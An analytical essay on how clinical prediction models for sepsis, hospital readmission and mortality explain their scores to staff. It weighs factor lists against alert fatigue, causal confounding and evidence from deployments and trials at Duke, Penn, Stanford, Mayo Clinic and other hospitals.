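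Ginestra, Giannini and Schweickert (2019), in *Clinician Perception of a Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System*, surveyed 180 nurses and 107 prescribers about 362 of these alerts. Within six hours, 42% of nurses and 16% of prescribers considered the alert helpful, while 30% of nurses and 9% of prescribers said it had changed the patient's care. An earlier conference abstract, *Clinician perception of the effectiveness of an automated early warning system*, reports complaints about irrelevant findings and abnormalities that staff already knew about.

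This result is disappointing, since the display showed the patient's values and their trends, which clinicians in interviews request most consistently. It may be partly explained by staff having already acted. Before the alert arrived, 27% of the alerted patients had active orders for at least two of antibiotics, blood cultures and lactate.

Reading time per true alert therefore understates how long staff spend reading for each true alert from which they learn something new. If they already suspected sepsis in half of the true cases, the time would double, to about 8.5 minutes at a PPV of 11.7%.

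### A call from a dedicated nurse

*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes Sepsis Watch, which Duke University Hospital launched in November 2018. The hospital kept the alerts away from busy emergency staff because its previous warning system had caused a lot of fatigue without improving outcomes. A rapid response nurse elsewhere in the hospital watches every emergency patient on a tablet, where colored cards show the level of risk. The nurse reviews the chart of anyone who has sepsis or is at high risk of it, then phones the emergency physician.

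The tablet gives no reasons for the score. Duke's clinical leaders were willing to give up interpretability for a better positive predictive value. They reasoned that sepsis has many causes and that the treatment is largely the same for all of them. They also agreed on a limit of about four high-risk alerts an hour, which they considered manageable for one nurse.

On an average day, about 14 patients met the sepsis criteria and 7 more were at high risk, so a nurse on a 12-hour shift would review about ten patients. A COMPOSER nurse would see that many in six months. That much practice would make it far easier to learn what to expect from a list of factors and which factors tend to be misleading.

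In interviews with seven emergency physicians and eight of the nurses, *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, 2020) found that physicians were more likely to ignore a pop-up than to ignore a person on the phone, but one complained that "every single call we get is completely disruptive to workflow." Nurses learned to group several patients into one call and to avoid shift changes. Some waited for more results before calling, which left less advance warning.

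Although Duke had given explanations a low priority, physicians asked for them, especially when a patient didn't look septic. One nurse said, "I don't know exactly why the app is populating them that way." One physician was confident that ordering blood cultures led to a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. The physician had no way to confirm this, but it is plausible because the model uses staff actions as inputs.

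A factor list on the tablet could have helped here by showing the nurse that a high score came mostly from the physician's own orders. The nurse might then have decided not to call. Duke's simpler solution was to stop requiring calls when physicians had clearly ruled out sepsis or already started treatment. This rule requires checking the orders and notes but doesn't require attributions.

A dedicated nurse also has disadvantages. A nurse working in another part of the hospital can look up a patient's hemoglobin result but can't examine the patient, and a convincing list might make the nurse argue harder for a false alert. The role also takes staff time, although Duke's nurses combined it with other duties. Neither study reports whether patients did better. Four of the 15 people interviewed had helped to design the program.

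### A score in the patient list

A score in the patient list doesn't interrupt staff, but they may not notice it. In *Clinician perspectives on how situational context and augmented intelligence design features impact* (2024), 12 clinicians worked through sepsis cases in a simulated EHR that displayed a risk score. They based their assessments on the clinical data and did not mention the score until the interviewers asked about it, but then discussed it in later cases.

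These clinicians thought scores would be most useful in a list of many patients, where they could help staff decide whom to see first. Within one patient's record, they wanted to see how the score had changed. Duke, by contrast, made the trend lines for sepsis risk less prominent on its screening tablet after the interviews. The two approaches are compatible, since someone scanning a whole department needs less detail than someone who has already opened a chart.

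Prescribers at Johns Hopkins eventually answered most of the alerts shown by a passive icon in the patient list, though they answered only 53% within an hour. That delay may be acceptable for a readmission score, but it is a long wait for a patient who is deteriorating quickly.

A list of 30 patients has no room for five factors each, which would be 150 entries. It could instead show each patient's score, the change since the last shift and perhaps the one measurement that changed the score most, with the full set of factors a click away. Unlike a pop-up, the list would also give staff some information about patients below the alert threshold. Similarly, Duke redesigned its tablet to keep every patient visible, removing an option that let nurses "snooze" a patient for 12 hours.

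### Faster dismissal or more reading?

People who favor showing factors in alerts sometimes argue that this reduces alert fatigue, because a nurse who can see why an alert appeared can quickly dismiss a false one. The opposing argument is that every list is one more thing to read. None of the deployments described here tested this by giving some staff the same alerts without the factors, and none reported how often staff read the explanation. San Diego and Johns Hopkins reported only how staff responded to the alerts.

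As a rough calculation, suppose that nurses respond to 100 flags with a PPV of 11.7%, that checking a patient takes five minutes, and that reading all the lists takes 50 minutes. The lists then save time if they let nurses dismiss more than ten of the 88 false flags, or about one in nine, without a check. That is easy to achieve, but dismissing the right flags is harder. If nurses dismissed true flags at the same rate, they would also miss about one of the 12 patients with sepsis.

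Some evidence suggests that clinicians can often name a reason to discount an alert. *Clinicians Are Skeptical of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis* describes a survey about an older, rule-based alert in Pennsylvania. In a third of cases, clinicians considered the values that triggered the alert erroneous or unimportant, though the survey did not check whether they were right.

However, in the CORONET experiment, explanations seemed to speed up agreement with the tool, not disagreement, and in the eye-tracking study, the feature list drew relatively little attention for its size. Staff who use the list will certainly have more to read, but it may not help them dismiss predictions faster while staying accurate.

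Pop-ups seem best suited to factors a nurse can judge at a glance. If a pop-up showed two or three values with their times and marked any staff actions, a nurse would need only a few seconds to see that a lactate result was from yesterday or that the doctor had already ordered blood cultures. The remaining factors could appear only after a click. A nurse who screens alerts all day could see the full list immediately.

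The full list may also be worth showing when a nurse is about to dismiss an alert. In San Diego, the answer "no infection suspected" stops COMPOSER's alerts for eight hours, and nurses sometimes chose it for patients who did have sepsis. Boussina and colleagues estimate that an 80-year-old man with sepsis and otherwise typical characteristics would get antibiotics 14.5 hours after arrival if the nurse chose that answer, compared with 7.7 hours if the nurse chose to notify the doctor. Much of the gap may exist because these patients looked less ill, but the harm from a wrong dismissal clearly outweighs the 30 seconds spent reading the list. A list shown at that point should include the factors that lower the risk, because otherwise nurses will see only reasons not to dismiss the alert, even when dismissing it is correct.

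## Can clinicians act on the factors listed?

Discharge staff usually have time to read a list of factors, but they can seldom change the ones at the top because most of the strongest predictors of readmission describe what has already happened to the patient. Staff can change some smaller factors, such as a missing follow-up appointment, but a factor's attribution doesn't show how much changing it would help the patient. No trial appears to have tested whether listing modifiable factors prevents readmissions.

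### What readmission scores are made of

Staff can change little of what goes into a readmission prediction, as two widely used points scores show. Van Walraven, Dhalla and colleagues (2010), in *Derivation and validation of an index to predict early death*, built the LACE index from the records of 4,812 patients in Ontario. They started with 48 variables and kept four: length of stay, acute (emergency) admission, comorbidity (other illnesses) and emergency department visits. Donzé, Williams and colleagues (2016), in *International Validity of the "HOSPITAL" Score to Predict 30-day Potentially Avoidable Readmissions*, tested the seven-item HOSPITAL score on 117,065 discharges in four countries and found an AUROC of 0.72.

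Consider an invented 78-year-old man with heart failure and chronic lung disease who is about to go home.

| | LACE points | HOSPITAL points |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-day stay | 5 | 2 |
| Emergency admission | 3 | 1 |
| Heart failure and lung disease | 5 | – |
| Three emergency visits in six months | 3 | – |
| Three admissions in the past year | – | 2 |
| CT scan (counts as a procedure) | – | 1 |
| Hemoglobin 11.2 | – | 1 |
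| Total | 16 | 7 |

A LACE score of 16 means a 30% risk of death or unplanned readmission within 30 days. A HOSPITAL score of 7 puts a patient in the high-risk group, 23% of whom had a potentially avoidable readmission.

Staff could still change only his hemoglobin. A transfusion could lower his HOSPITAL score to 6 and move him to the intermediate group, but Donzé and colleagues use this example to warn against treating the predictors as advice. Similarly, his LACE risk would have been 27% if the hospital had sent him home two days earlier, but leaving before he was ready might well have led to his readmission.

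Past admissions and emergency visits predict well partly because they reflect many problems, including severe illness, difficulty with medicines and a lack of help at home. Modifiable factors often vary too little between patients to predict as well. In the Ontario study, about 95% of patients had a regular physician, whether or not they later died or returned to hospital. Age can't be changed either, but neither score includes it. Van Walraven and colleagues found that it added too little to the prediction once they had the other four items.

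Many things that staff could change are also missing from the data. Po, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge* that a caregiver's capacity to help or a patient's understanding of health information may appear only in nursing assessments or free text. In their model, from a Taiwanese hospital, the main diagnosis group accounts for 85% of total feature importance and discharge destination for only 1%.

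One category in that diagnosis group, "planned admission or discharge", accounts for 62% of the total importance. About three-quarters of the patients in this category came back within 30 days, and many of those returns may have been scheduled. A nurse who saw this factor at the top of a list might correctly conclude that the patient's return didn't need to be prevented.

Deterioration scores rely more on measurements that can change, but changing a measurement doesn't necessarily treat its cause. The woman with the hip repair has a heart rate of 112, which adds two points to her NEWS2 total. A drug that slowed her pulse to 88 would remove both points but could be dangerous, because her heart is beating faster to make up for the blood she has lost.

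### Two lists for one patient

Suppose a more complex model also gives the man a 30% risk of readmission, against a baseline of 12%. A hospital could show the five largest factors or only those that staff can change.

| Top five factors | Modifiable factors only |
|---|---|
| Three admissions in the past year: +7 | No follow-up appointment: +6 |
| No follow-up appointment: +6 | No pharmacist review of 12 medicines: +2 |
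| Heart failure: +4 | No home-care referral: +1 |
| Eight-day stay: +3 | |
| Age 78: +3 | |

The list on the right gives a nurse three clear tasks that could be finished in a morning. The list on the left gives only one, but it gives a better picture of why the patient is at risk. Even a factor that nobody can change can lead staff to something they can change. For example, the list on the left might prompt the nurse to read the notes from his last three admissions. If he ran out of his heart failure medicine each time, the most useful step would be to make sure he can get more, and neither list mentions that step.

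The nurse might also wrongly expect the three tasks to reduce the man's risk from 30% to 21%, because the three factors on the modifiable list add up to 9 percentage points.

### Why 6 points on the list are not 6 points of risk

Even the score may not fall by 6 points when the nurse books an appointment. Suppose a quarter of all patients leave without one, and the model adds 8 points to each of their scores. The baseline then includes 2 points for missing appointments, a quarter of 8, so the man's attribution is only the remaining 6. Booking the appointment removes all 8 points and lowers his score to 22%.

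His actual risk may fall by much less. The table gives the risk of readmission for patients whose records otherwise match his, but these patients may differ in ways their records do not show. Suppose some have an unstable home situation, and those patients are less likely to get an appointment.

| | With appointment | Without appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Stable home | 18% | 20% |
| Unstable home | 38% | 40% |
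| Share with an unstable home | 20% | 50% |
| Average risk | 22% | 30% |

The model can learn only the averages in the bottom row, which differ by 8 points. But an appointment lowers the risk by 2 points for either kind of patient. The other 6 points come from the patients' homes, which an appointment doesn't change. The attribution is therefore 6 points, the change in the score is 8 points, and the benefit to the patient is 2 points.

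Treatment confounding could also make a helpful appointment look useless or even harmful if doctors book appointments mainly for patients who worry them. A counterfactual explanation, such as "with an appointment, the risk would be 22%", has the same weakness because it describes only how the model's score would change, not the patient's actual risk.

### What would justify the advice

To interpret the 6 points as the benefit of an appointment, a hospital would need evidence about the effect of appointments, not about the model. The best evidence would come from a trial that booked appointments for a random subset of flagged patients and compared their readmissions with those of the other flagged patients. Without a trial, researchers could look for patients who went without an appointment by chance, such as those who went home on a day when the clinic's booking desk was closed. Adjusting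 for differences in the health record would help less, because the record omits many of the reasons patients leave without an appointment.

Detecting small benefits requires large trials. A trial would need about 850 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 24%, and about 8,000 in each group for a fall from 30% to 28%.

A trial should also examine which patients benefit. Po and colleagues point out that a model may rank patients by risk without identifying which of them will respond to a particular service. If a follow-up call lowers one patient's risk from 30% to 28% and another's from 15% to 10%, a nurse with time for one call should call the second patient, although the first has the higher risk score.

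The most relevant trial so far is discouraging. In *Effects of a Multimodal Transitional Care Intervention in Patients at High Risk*, Donzé, John and colleagues randomized 1,386 patients at four Swiss hospitals between 2018 and 2020, all with a raised score on a simplified version of HOSPITAL. Half got a package that included a check of their medication lists, a 15-minute teaching session, a planned visit to their own doctor within seven days and two phone calls. Within 30 days, 21% of the patients who got the package and 19% of those who got usual care had died or had an unplanned readmission. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.5 percentage points better with the package to 5.9 points worse, so the trial is strong evidence against a benefit as large as 6 points.

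The trial found no evidence that the package changed patients' use of health care after discharge, including visits to their doctor, so it does not prove that seeing a doctor is useless. Many patients in the usual-care group probably arranged visits themselves. Everyone in the other group was offered the same package, so the trial did not test whether choosing services according to each patient's listed factors would work better.

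A similar pilot at the University of Maryland will randomly assign patients flagged by an AI readmission score to usual care or to extra teaching, home health services and team discussion, according to a trial listing on a website run by Veeva, a clinical-trials software company. The pilot could show whether the support helps flagged patients, but not whether a list of factors helps staff choose the support.

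### La Crosse: factors with recommendations

From November 2018 to April 2019, a Mayo Clinic Health System hospital in La Crosse, Wisconsin, used a commercial tool that produced a report each morning on every high-risk patient. The report gave the patient's risk category, the factors behind it and recommendations meant to address those factors, drawn from a set of 26. These included referral to a dietitian, a plan for monitoring weight and closer coordination with the patient's usual doctor. Staff put a purple dot beside the patient's name on the ward whiteboard and discussed the recommendations at a daily meeting.

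The readmission rate was 8.1% during the pilot, down from 11.4% in the same months a year earlier. At three similar hospitals without the tool, it fell from 9.3% to 8.8%. Subtracting that 0.5-point drop leaves a reduction of 2.8 percentage points, about a quarter of the original rate.

This is a large improvement, and the comparison hospitals make it more convincing than a before-and-after result alone. But only one hospital used the tool, so the effects of any other change there that winter would look like effects of the tool. La Crosse also started with a higher rate than the comparison hospitals, and unusually high rates tend to fall on their own.

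Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. The tool flagged 611 of the 2,460 hospital stays during the pilot, and 34% of high-risk patients were reportedly readmitted. That would be about 208 readmissions, but the hospital-wide rate of 8.1% implies only about 199 in total. The two rates must therefore cover different sets of patients or count readmissions differently, so the reported fall from 43% to 34% in the high-risk group is hard to interpret.

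Even if the tool caused the whole improvement, the recommendations may have contributed little. Staff complained that they were often inappropriate or not useful, and that very different patients got the same ones. The project team concluded that for most patients they amounted to a standard checklist. The team thought the tool helped mainly by identifying high-risk patients, which prompted staff to discuss them. A purple dot marking those patients could prompt the same discussion without listing any factors.

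### San Francisco: a checklist without factors

A later program at Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital linked the score directly to an action. *Reducing Readmissions in the Safety Net Through AI and Automation* (2025) describes how the hospital found that heart failure accounted for more than 40% of its readmissions, then built a checklist into the EHR for every patient with heart failure. The checklist covered treatment, social needs and follow-up within seven days. A high risk score prompted staff to make a high-priority referral, and a specialist team met monthly to plan care for the patients at highest risk.

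Readmissions after a heart failure stay fell from 27.9% to 23.9%, and the odds of readmission declined faster than at five comparable hospitals. As in La Crosse, the hospital was performing poorly at the start, with the highest readmission rate in its comparison group. The evaluation can't separate the model's effect from the checklist's. It suggests that hospitals without predictive AI could still improve care with tools like the checklist.

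The hospital got its ideas for action from its own analysis, not from the model's factors. That analysis had identified methamphetamine use as a major risk for patients with heart failure, and the program directed most of its social support toward substance use. The first model, supplied by Epic, included no social factors, so a list of its top factors could not have suggested this support.

Clinicians would not have got many more ideas for what to do from the factors in the hospital's own replacement model. *Implementing a Predictive Model to Reduce Hospital Readmissions* (Gasga, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) lists the model's three most predictive features as past emergency visits and the latest results of two blood tests. The developers had to connect each feature to the live EHR by hand, which limited them to 50 of more than 3,000. As a result, many modifiable factors could never appear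 on a list. The paper also describes a randomized trial in outpatient clinics, in which groups of patients or clinics start using the tool at different times. The trial will test the score and the guidance together.

### Sepsis models and treatment decisions

There is even less evidence for intensive care, where staff can change treatment within minutes. Few of the 75 sepsis studies that Mazza and colleagues reviewed linked their explanations to clinicians' decisions, and only three included a prospective evaluation.

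These explanations most often highlighted factors such as age, lactate, kidney function and vasopressor use. Mazza and colleagues warn that feature importance does not establish causality. They argue that a useful model should help answer a specific question, such as whether to call a senior doctor, monitor the patient more closely or reconsider the goals of care. The score alone might be enough to answer the first two questions, but deciding to change a drug requires evidence about that drug.

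The associations may also be specific to one hospital, because 69 of the 75 studies used versions of MIMIC, a public database from a single hospital in Boston. Many of the models therefore reflect the same doctors' treatment habits. A factor that looks modifiable in those data could have a different attribution at a hospital that treats sepsis differently, even if changing it would help patients equally at both hospitals.

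### Showing fixed and modifiable factors apart

Clinicians in interviews often asked what to do next, which is a good reason to make modifiable factors easy to find. The main objection to showing only those factors is that the list would misstate why the score is high. The man's list would suggest that his risk comes mostly from unfinished paperwork, when his past admissions and heart failure contribute more.

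Hiding the fixed factors also makes some wrong predictions harder to catch. Suppose his three "admissions" were scheduled day visits for iron infusions that the hospital's software had miscategorized. A nurse who knew him could spot the error immediately on the full list, but not on the modifiable list, which would omit the admissions.

Retraining the model without the fixed factors would make matters worse. The model would be less accurate, and it would probably attribute some of the risk from past admissions to the missing appointment, because patients who return often may also tend to leave without follow-up. The missing appointment's attribution might grow from 6 points to 9, although booking an appointment would help no more than before.

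A hospital can avoid these problems by showing the two kinds of information separately. One part of the screen would explain the score by listing the largest factors and their points, whether or not clinicians can change them. The other would list things to check before discharge, such as "no follow-up appointment booked" and "pharmacist review not done", without points, because a number beside a task could be mistaken for the expected benefit of doing it. Staff could order the tasks by the strength of the evidence that each one helps patients like this man. A pharmacist review might then come before the appointment, even though its attribution is a third as large.

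## How should a mortality prediction be explained when it prompts a conversation about dying?

Some hospitals use predictions of death to find patients who haven't been asked what care they would want near the end of life. The message to the clinician often contains little more than the patient's name. In a large randomized trial at the University of Pennsylvania, such messages roughly quadrupled conversations with high-risk patients, so clinicians don't seem to need reasons for the prediction to start talking. Reasons may still help a clinician who doesn't know the patient judge the prediction, but no trial appears to have compared the same prediction with and without them.

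### A conversation instead of a treatment

In a serious illness conversation, a form of advance care planning, a clinician asks patients what they understand about their illness, what matters most to them and which treatments they would accept. Some programs also offer palliative care, in which specialists treat symptoms and support people with serious illness, often alongside treatment of the disease.

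In *Improving Palliative Care with Deep Learning*, Avati, Jung and colleagues (2017) trained a Stanford model to predict deaths three to twelve months away. They considered less than three months too short a time to arrange palliative care, and deaths more than twelve months away too hard to predict.

Factors that nobody can change are useful in a conversation about dying. The 78-year-old man with heart failure in the earlier readmission example had been admitted three times in a year. A discharge planner could not change that, but a doctor could begin the conversation by asking him what those admissions were like.

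A false alarm can frighten a patient, take up a long appointment or lead someone to give up a treatment that would have helped. But the conversation can still be worthwhile if the patient lives. Stanford's palliative care team reviewed the charts of 50 patients with very high scores and judged all of them suitable for referral, even if they survived more than a year. Because the team reviewed only high-scoring patients, we don't know how many lower-scoring patients it would have judged suitable.

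### From the score to the message

Four programs show how much the messages vary. Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020) describe the Penn trial in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*. Li, Smith and colleagues (2022) describe the program on Stanford's hospital wards in *Using AI to Empower Collaborative Team Workflows*, and Stanford Medicine's *Use of Machine Learning, EHR Design and Reporting to Increase Advance Care* (2023) covers the one in its cancer clinics. Wilson, Philpot and colleagues (2021) set out the plan for a trial at two Mayo Clinic hospitals in *Improving time to palliative care review with predictive modeling*.

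| Program | Prediction | Who receives it | What they see | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn cancer clinics | Death within 180 days | Oncology clinicians | Weekly list of up to six names, then a text on the morning of the visit | None described |
| Stanford wards | Death within 12 months | The whole care team | A flag in the patient list | No |
| Stanford cancer clinics | Survival time | Oncology clinicians | Weekly email with a range, such as 6 to 12 months | None described |
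| Mayo Clinic wards | Need for palliative care | Palliative care specialists | Daily list of 12 names with scores | Yes |

At Penn, the algorithm ran every Thursday on the records of patients with appointments the following week. Clinicians got an email showing how their number of conversations compared with their colleagues', with a link to the list of patients. The list gave the date and author of any earlier conversation beside each name, along with a box to decline the reminder. It never included patients with a predicted risk below 10%.

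On Stanford's wards, software recalculated each patient's risk of dying every 24 hours and flagged patients above a threshold. In an earlier test, 60% of flagged patients died within a year. Li and colleagues did not show clinicians the predicted risk or the factors contributing to it, partly because they had not optimized the model for calibration. Any trained member of the team could start the conversation with a patient, but only physicians were supposed to discuss prognosis.

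The Mayo model predicts who needs palliative care rather than who will die, because many people at risk of death don't need palliative care specialists, and many who do need them are not close to death. An operator removes unsuitable patients from the ranking and emails the palliative care team a list of the top 12, with the factors driving each score. A specialist then decides whether to approach each patient's own doctors.

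### What happened to the number of conversations

The Penn trial included 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients. All the clinics started without the messages and adopted them in random order. The table shows how many visits led to a documented serious illness conversation, with the second row calculated from the published totals.

| | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | 77 of 2,125 (3.6%) | 304 of 1,999 (15.2%) |
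| Other patients | 78 of 10,045 (0.8%) | 328 of 11,890 (2.8%) |

The messages clearly worked, although about 85% of high-risk visits still had no documented conversation. More than half of the conversations in the message period were with patients whom the algorithm had not classed as high-risk, so factor lists for the flagged patients could hardly have prompted them. Manz and colleagues suggest that clinicians had become used to thinking about the risk of death. They also suspect that the automatic text reminder had the largest effect, but the trial tested all the components together.

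Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, followed the program for 40 weeks. Clinicians had conversations at 13.5% of visits with high-risk patients when the messages were in use and 3.4% when they were not. Among patients who died, 7.5% received chemotherapy or immunotherapy in their last 14 days with the messages and 10.4% without. Deaths in the hospital, intensive-care stays and hospice use did not change significantly.

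The fall in late cancer treatment is encouraging, but its size is uncertain. The odds ratio is about 0.70 in the raw data and 0.25 after adjustment. The overall adjusted ratio is also lower than the separate adjusted ratios for high-risk patients (0.37) and other patients (0.84), so the estimate seems to depend heavily on the statistical model.

The algorithm also missed many deaths. Of the 1,417 patients who died during follow-up, 622 (44%) were not in the high-risk group. *Trajectories of mortality risk among patients with cancer and associated end-of-life utilization* identifies a group whose predicted risk rises only close to death. These patients were less likely to get recommended end-of-life care, and an alert may come too late to help them, however well it is explained.

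Stanford's results are harder to interpret. Its wards met a target of documenting conversations for 10% of flagged patients, but had no comparison group. In the cancer clinics, 25.1% of patients in the program completed advance care planning, compared with 3.7% across the cancer service. The program also hired care coaches to phone patients, which could explain much of the difference.

*Effect of an artificial intelligence decision support tool on palliative care referral*, by Wilson, Ramar and colleagues, reports Mayo Clinic's randomized trial, the main test of a program that showed the reasons for its predictions. Mayo Clinic reports 44% more timely referrals and 25% fewer readmissions within 60 days. It also mentions better quality of life, but the trial's protocol lists no measure of this. Under the protocol, specialists received the contributing factors for patients in both arms but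 contacted the patients' doctors in only one, so the trial tested the effect of that contact rather than of the factor list.

Newer programs leave the same gap. *Improving End-of-Life Care through AI-Based Clinical Decision Support* (Saleska, Moore and colleagues, 2025) describes eight hospitals in the BJC HealthCare system where a staff member messages the doctor personally. Doctors answered 93% of the messages. For patients without an earlier conversation, 54% of the doctors who answered chose to start one and another 24% asked palliative care to do it. Conversations rose from 1.2% of hospital encounters in 2021 to 6.7% in 2024. This was a before-and-after comparison of a program that also trained clinicians and expanded palliative care.

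Winship Cancer Institute's *Algorithm-based approach improves access to palliative care* reports a 2025 trial in which automated referrals significantly increased the use of palliative care in advanced cancer. *Automated EHR Alerts Strengthen Palliative Care Access* covers a pooled analysis in which automated alerts tended to increase palliative care consultations, though the results varied substantially. These results support prompting clinicians but provide little evidence about what a prompt should contain.

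### Two factor lists from Stanford

The original Stanford model was a neural network with 13,654 inputs, mostly counts of diagnoses, procedures, prescriptions and visits over the past year. To explain a score, the software deleted every occurrence of one code from the patient's record and measured how far the predicted risk fell. It listed up to five items of each type. Avati and colleagues published two of these lists, one for a correct prediction and one for a wrong one.

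| | Patient who died within the year | Patient who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 94.6% | 90.9% |
| Largest factor | History of bladder cancer: 0.5 points | Number of scans: 22.4 points |
| Second | History of prostate cancer: 0.2 points | Cancer spread to the liver: 13.0 points |
| Third | Pathology consultation during surgery: 0.2 points | Rectal cancer: 12.5 points |

The list for the correct prediction looks much weaker. Its 15 factors add up to less than 2 points, although the score is almost 95%. This is probably because the record held so much overlapping evidence that deleting any one item barely changed the score. The Johns Hopkins stars could miss important measurements for the same reason. A doctor might also take "history of" to mean that the cancers were cured, and wrongly dismiss the prediction.

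The other list would probably convince most doctors, yet the patient survived the year. Its largest factor, the number of scans, partly reflects how closely doctors were watching the patient. The two lists would have misled doctors who used them to check the prediction. The second list is still a very good reason to talk, because someone whose cancer has spread to the liver should have the chance to discuss the future whether or not they die within twelve months.

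### What clinicians say about reasons and numbers

Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* summarizes interviews with 29 oncology clinicians. Many of their comments were about being prompted rather than informed. One physician wanted a reminder because "sometimes us physicians can even fool ourselves to thinking that things are okay." Clinicians were also uneasy about black-box predictions because, with a simple risk score, they know which variables matter most. They worried about accuracy and about colleagues relying on the algorithm more than on their own judgment.

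*An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death* (Bruun, White and colleagues, 2022) provides some support for that last worry. Clinicians in the trial gave more weight to a prognostic algorithm than to a clinician from another profession.

An unexplained estimate can improve a prognosis. Parikh and colleagues asked 51 oncologists to estimate survival for invented patients with advanced lung cancer. The oncologists' accuracy was 54.9% at first and improved by an average of 20.9% after they saw a black-box estimate. The researchers judged accuracy against an established prognostic index rather than how long real patients lived, so the experiment partly measured whether oncologists would move toward a sensible number.

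Researchers at Stanford showed ten clinicians an audit of the model's reliability and fairness. All ten said that the model's overall performance and its performance in subgroups would affect whether they used it, and nine said the same about its calibration. The group was very small and was answering direct questions, but a list of factors for an individual patient cannot provide this information.

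The Penn clinicians feared that patients would find a prediction in their online record with nobody there to explain it. Saying nothing to patients also has a drawback, since Hildebrand, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Study of Patient and Physician Attitudes Toward Automated Prognostic Models*, note that many patients with cancer are unaware of their general prognosis. Stanford's care coaches discussed goals with patients but left prognosis to clinicians.

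A clinician who shares the predicted risk with a patient needs good calibration more than attributions. If the model predicts a 35% risk of dying within six months, the clinician can explain that about 65 of 100 similar patients would still be alive after that time, but only if about 35% of patients with this score actually die within six months. "Heart failure adds 9 points" would mean little to most patients, and some might hear it as a promise that treating their heart would remove those points.

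### Predictions that confirm themselves

A prediction of death can change care in a way that makes death more likely. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 60% risk of dying within a year, but only 50 would die with their usual treatment. When the hospital starts showing doctors the scores, they become less willing to offer intensive care or another round of treatment, and ten more patients die. The death rate is now 60%, so the model looks calibrated. A model retrained on these records will predict the higher rate.

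This is the asthma problem in reverse, because withheld treatment would make these patients look more certain to die than they were.

A doctor could not detect the error from a factor list. An unchanged model gives the same attributions before and after the hospital turns the scores on, because the patients have the same illnesses, ages and past admissions. After retraining, the list might offer a clue if the model's inputs include decisions about care. From an entry such as "Palliative care consultation: +8" or "do-not-resuscitate order: +12", a doctor could see that the score partly reflects what colleagues had already concluded. Even then, the doctor couldn't tell from the list whether the decision had shortened anyone's life.

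An earlier death is not always a harm, since a patient who understands the prognosis may decline more chemotherapy and accept a shorter life at home. The danger is that doctors stop offering treatment without asking the patient, or that patients make choices based on a wrong prognosis. Stanford told its oncology clinicians not to use the predictions for treatment decisions. This rule is sensible but hard to follow, because a conversation about goals is supposed to influence treatment.

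Researchers can detect self-confirmation by calculating some patients' scores without showing them to clinicians, then comparing these patients' survival with that of patients whose equal scores were shown. Penn's algorithm calculated scores without showing them before each clinic joined the program, so the trial created such a group. But its published end-of-life outcomes describe the care of people who died, and do not compare how long high-risk patients lived with and without the messages. The 35.2% death rate among high-risk patients during follow-up doesn't provide this comparison either, because it combines the periods before and after clinics joined.

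### Reasons, or a short list of names?

The argument for listing flagged patients without reasons is that clinicians often know a patient is very ill and still put off the conversation. Physicians at Stanford commonly told Li and colleagues that the flags gave them no new information, yet these physicians often had not done the planning. Explaining the flags would not have helped much with this delay. A default reminder and permission for other staff to start the conversation address it directly.

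The case for giving reasons is strongest when the reader has never met the patient. For a Mayo specialist deciding which of 12 unfamiliar patients to pursue, "two admissions for heart failure since June" is a better start than a score of 40. Reasons can also expose bad data. Stanford did show factors for its separate deterioration alert, and Li and colleagues found them useful for checking whether a surprising prediction came from incorrect or outdated entries. A wrongly coded cancer diagnosis could do far more damage in a conversation about dying than in most alerts, and the clinician has days to check it. At 30 seconds each, reading the factors for six patients a week would take three minutes.

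An oncologist who has treated someone for years probably needs only published calibration figures and a short list of flagged patients' names. A clinician new to the patient should also see the main diagnoses and recent events behind the score, with dates, and with past illnesses marked as past. Attribution points add little for either clinician. Either can then open the conversation with what has happened to the patient, which both clinician and patient can discuss, rather than with the algorithm.
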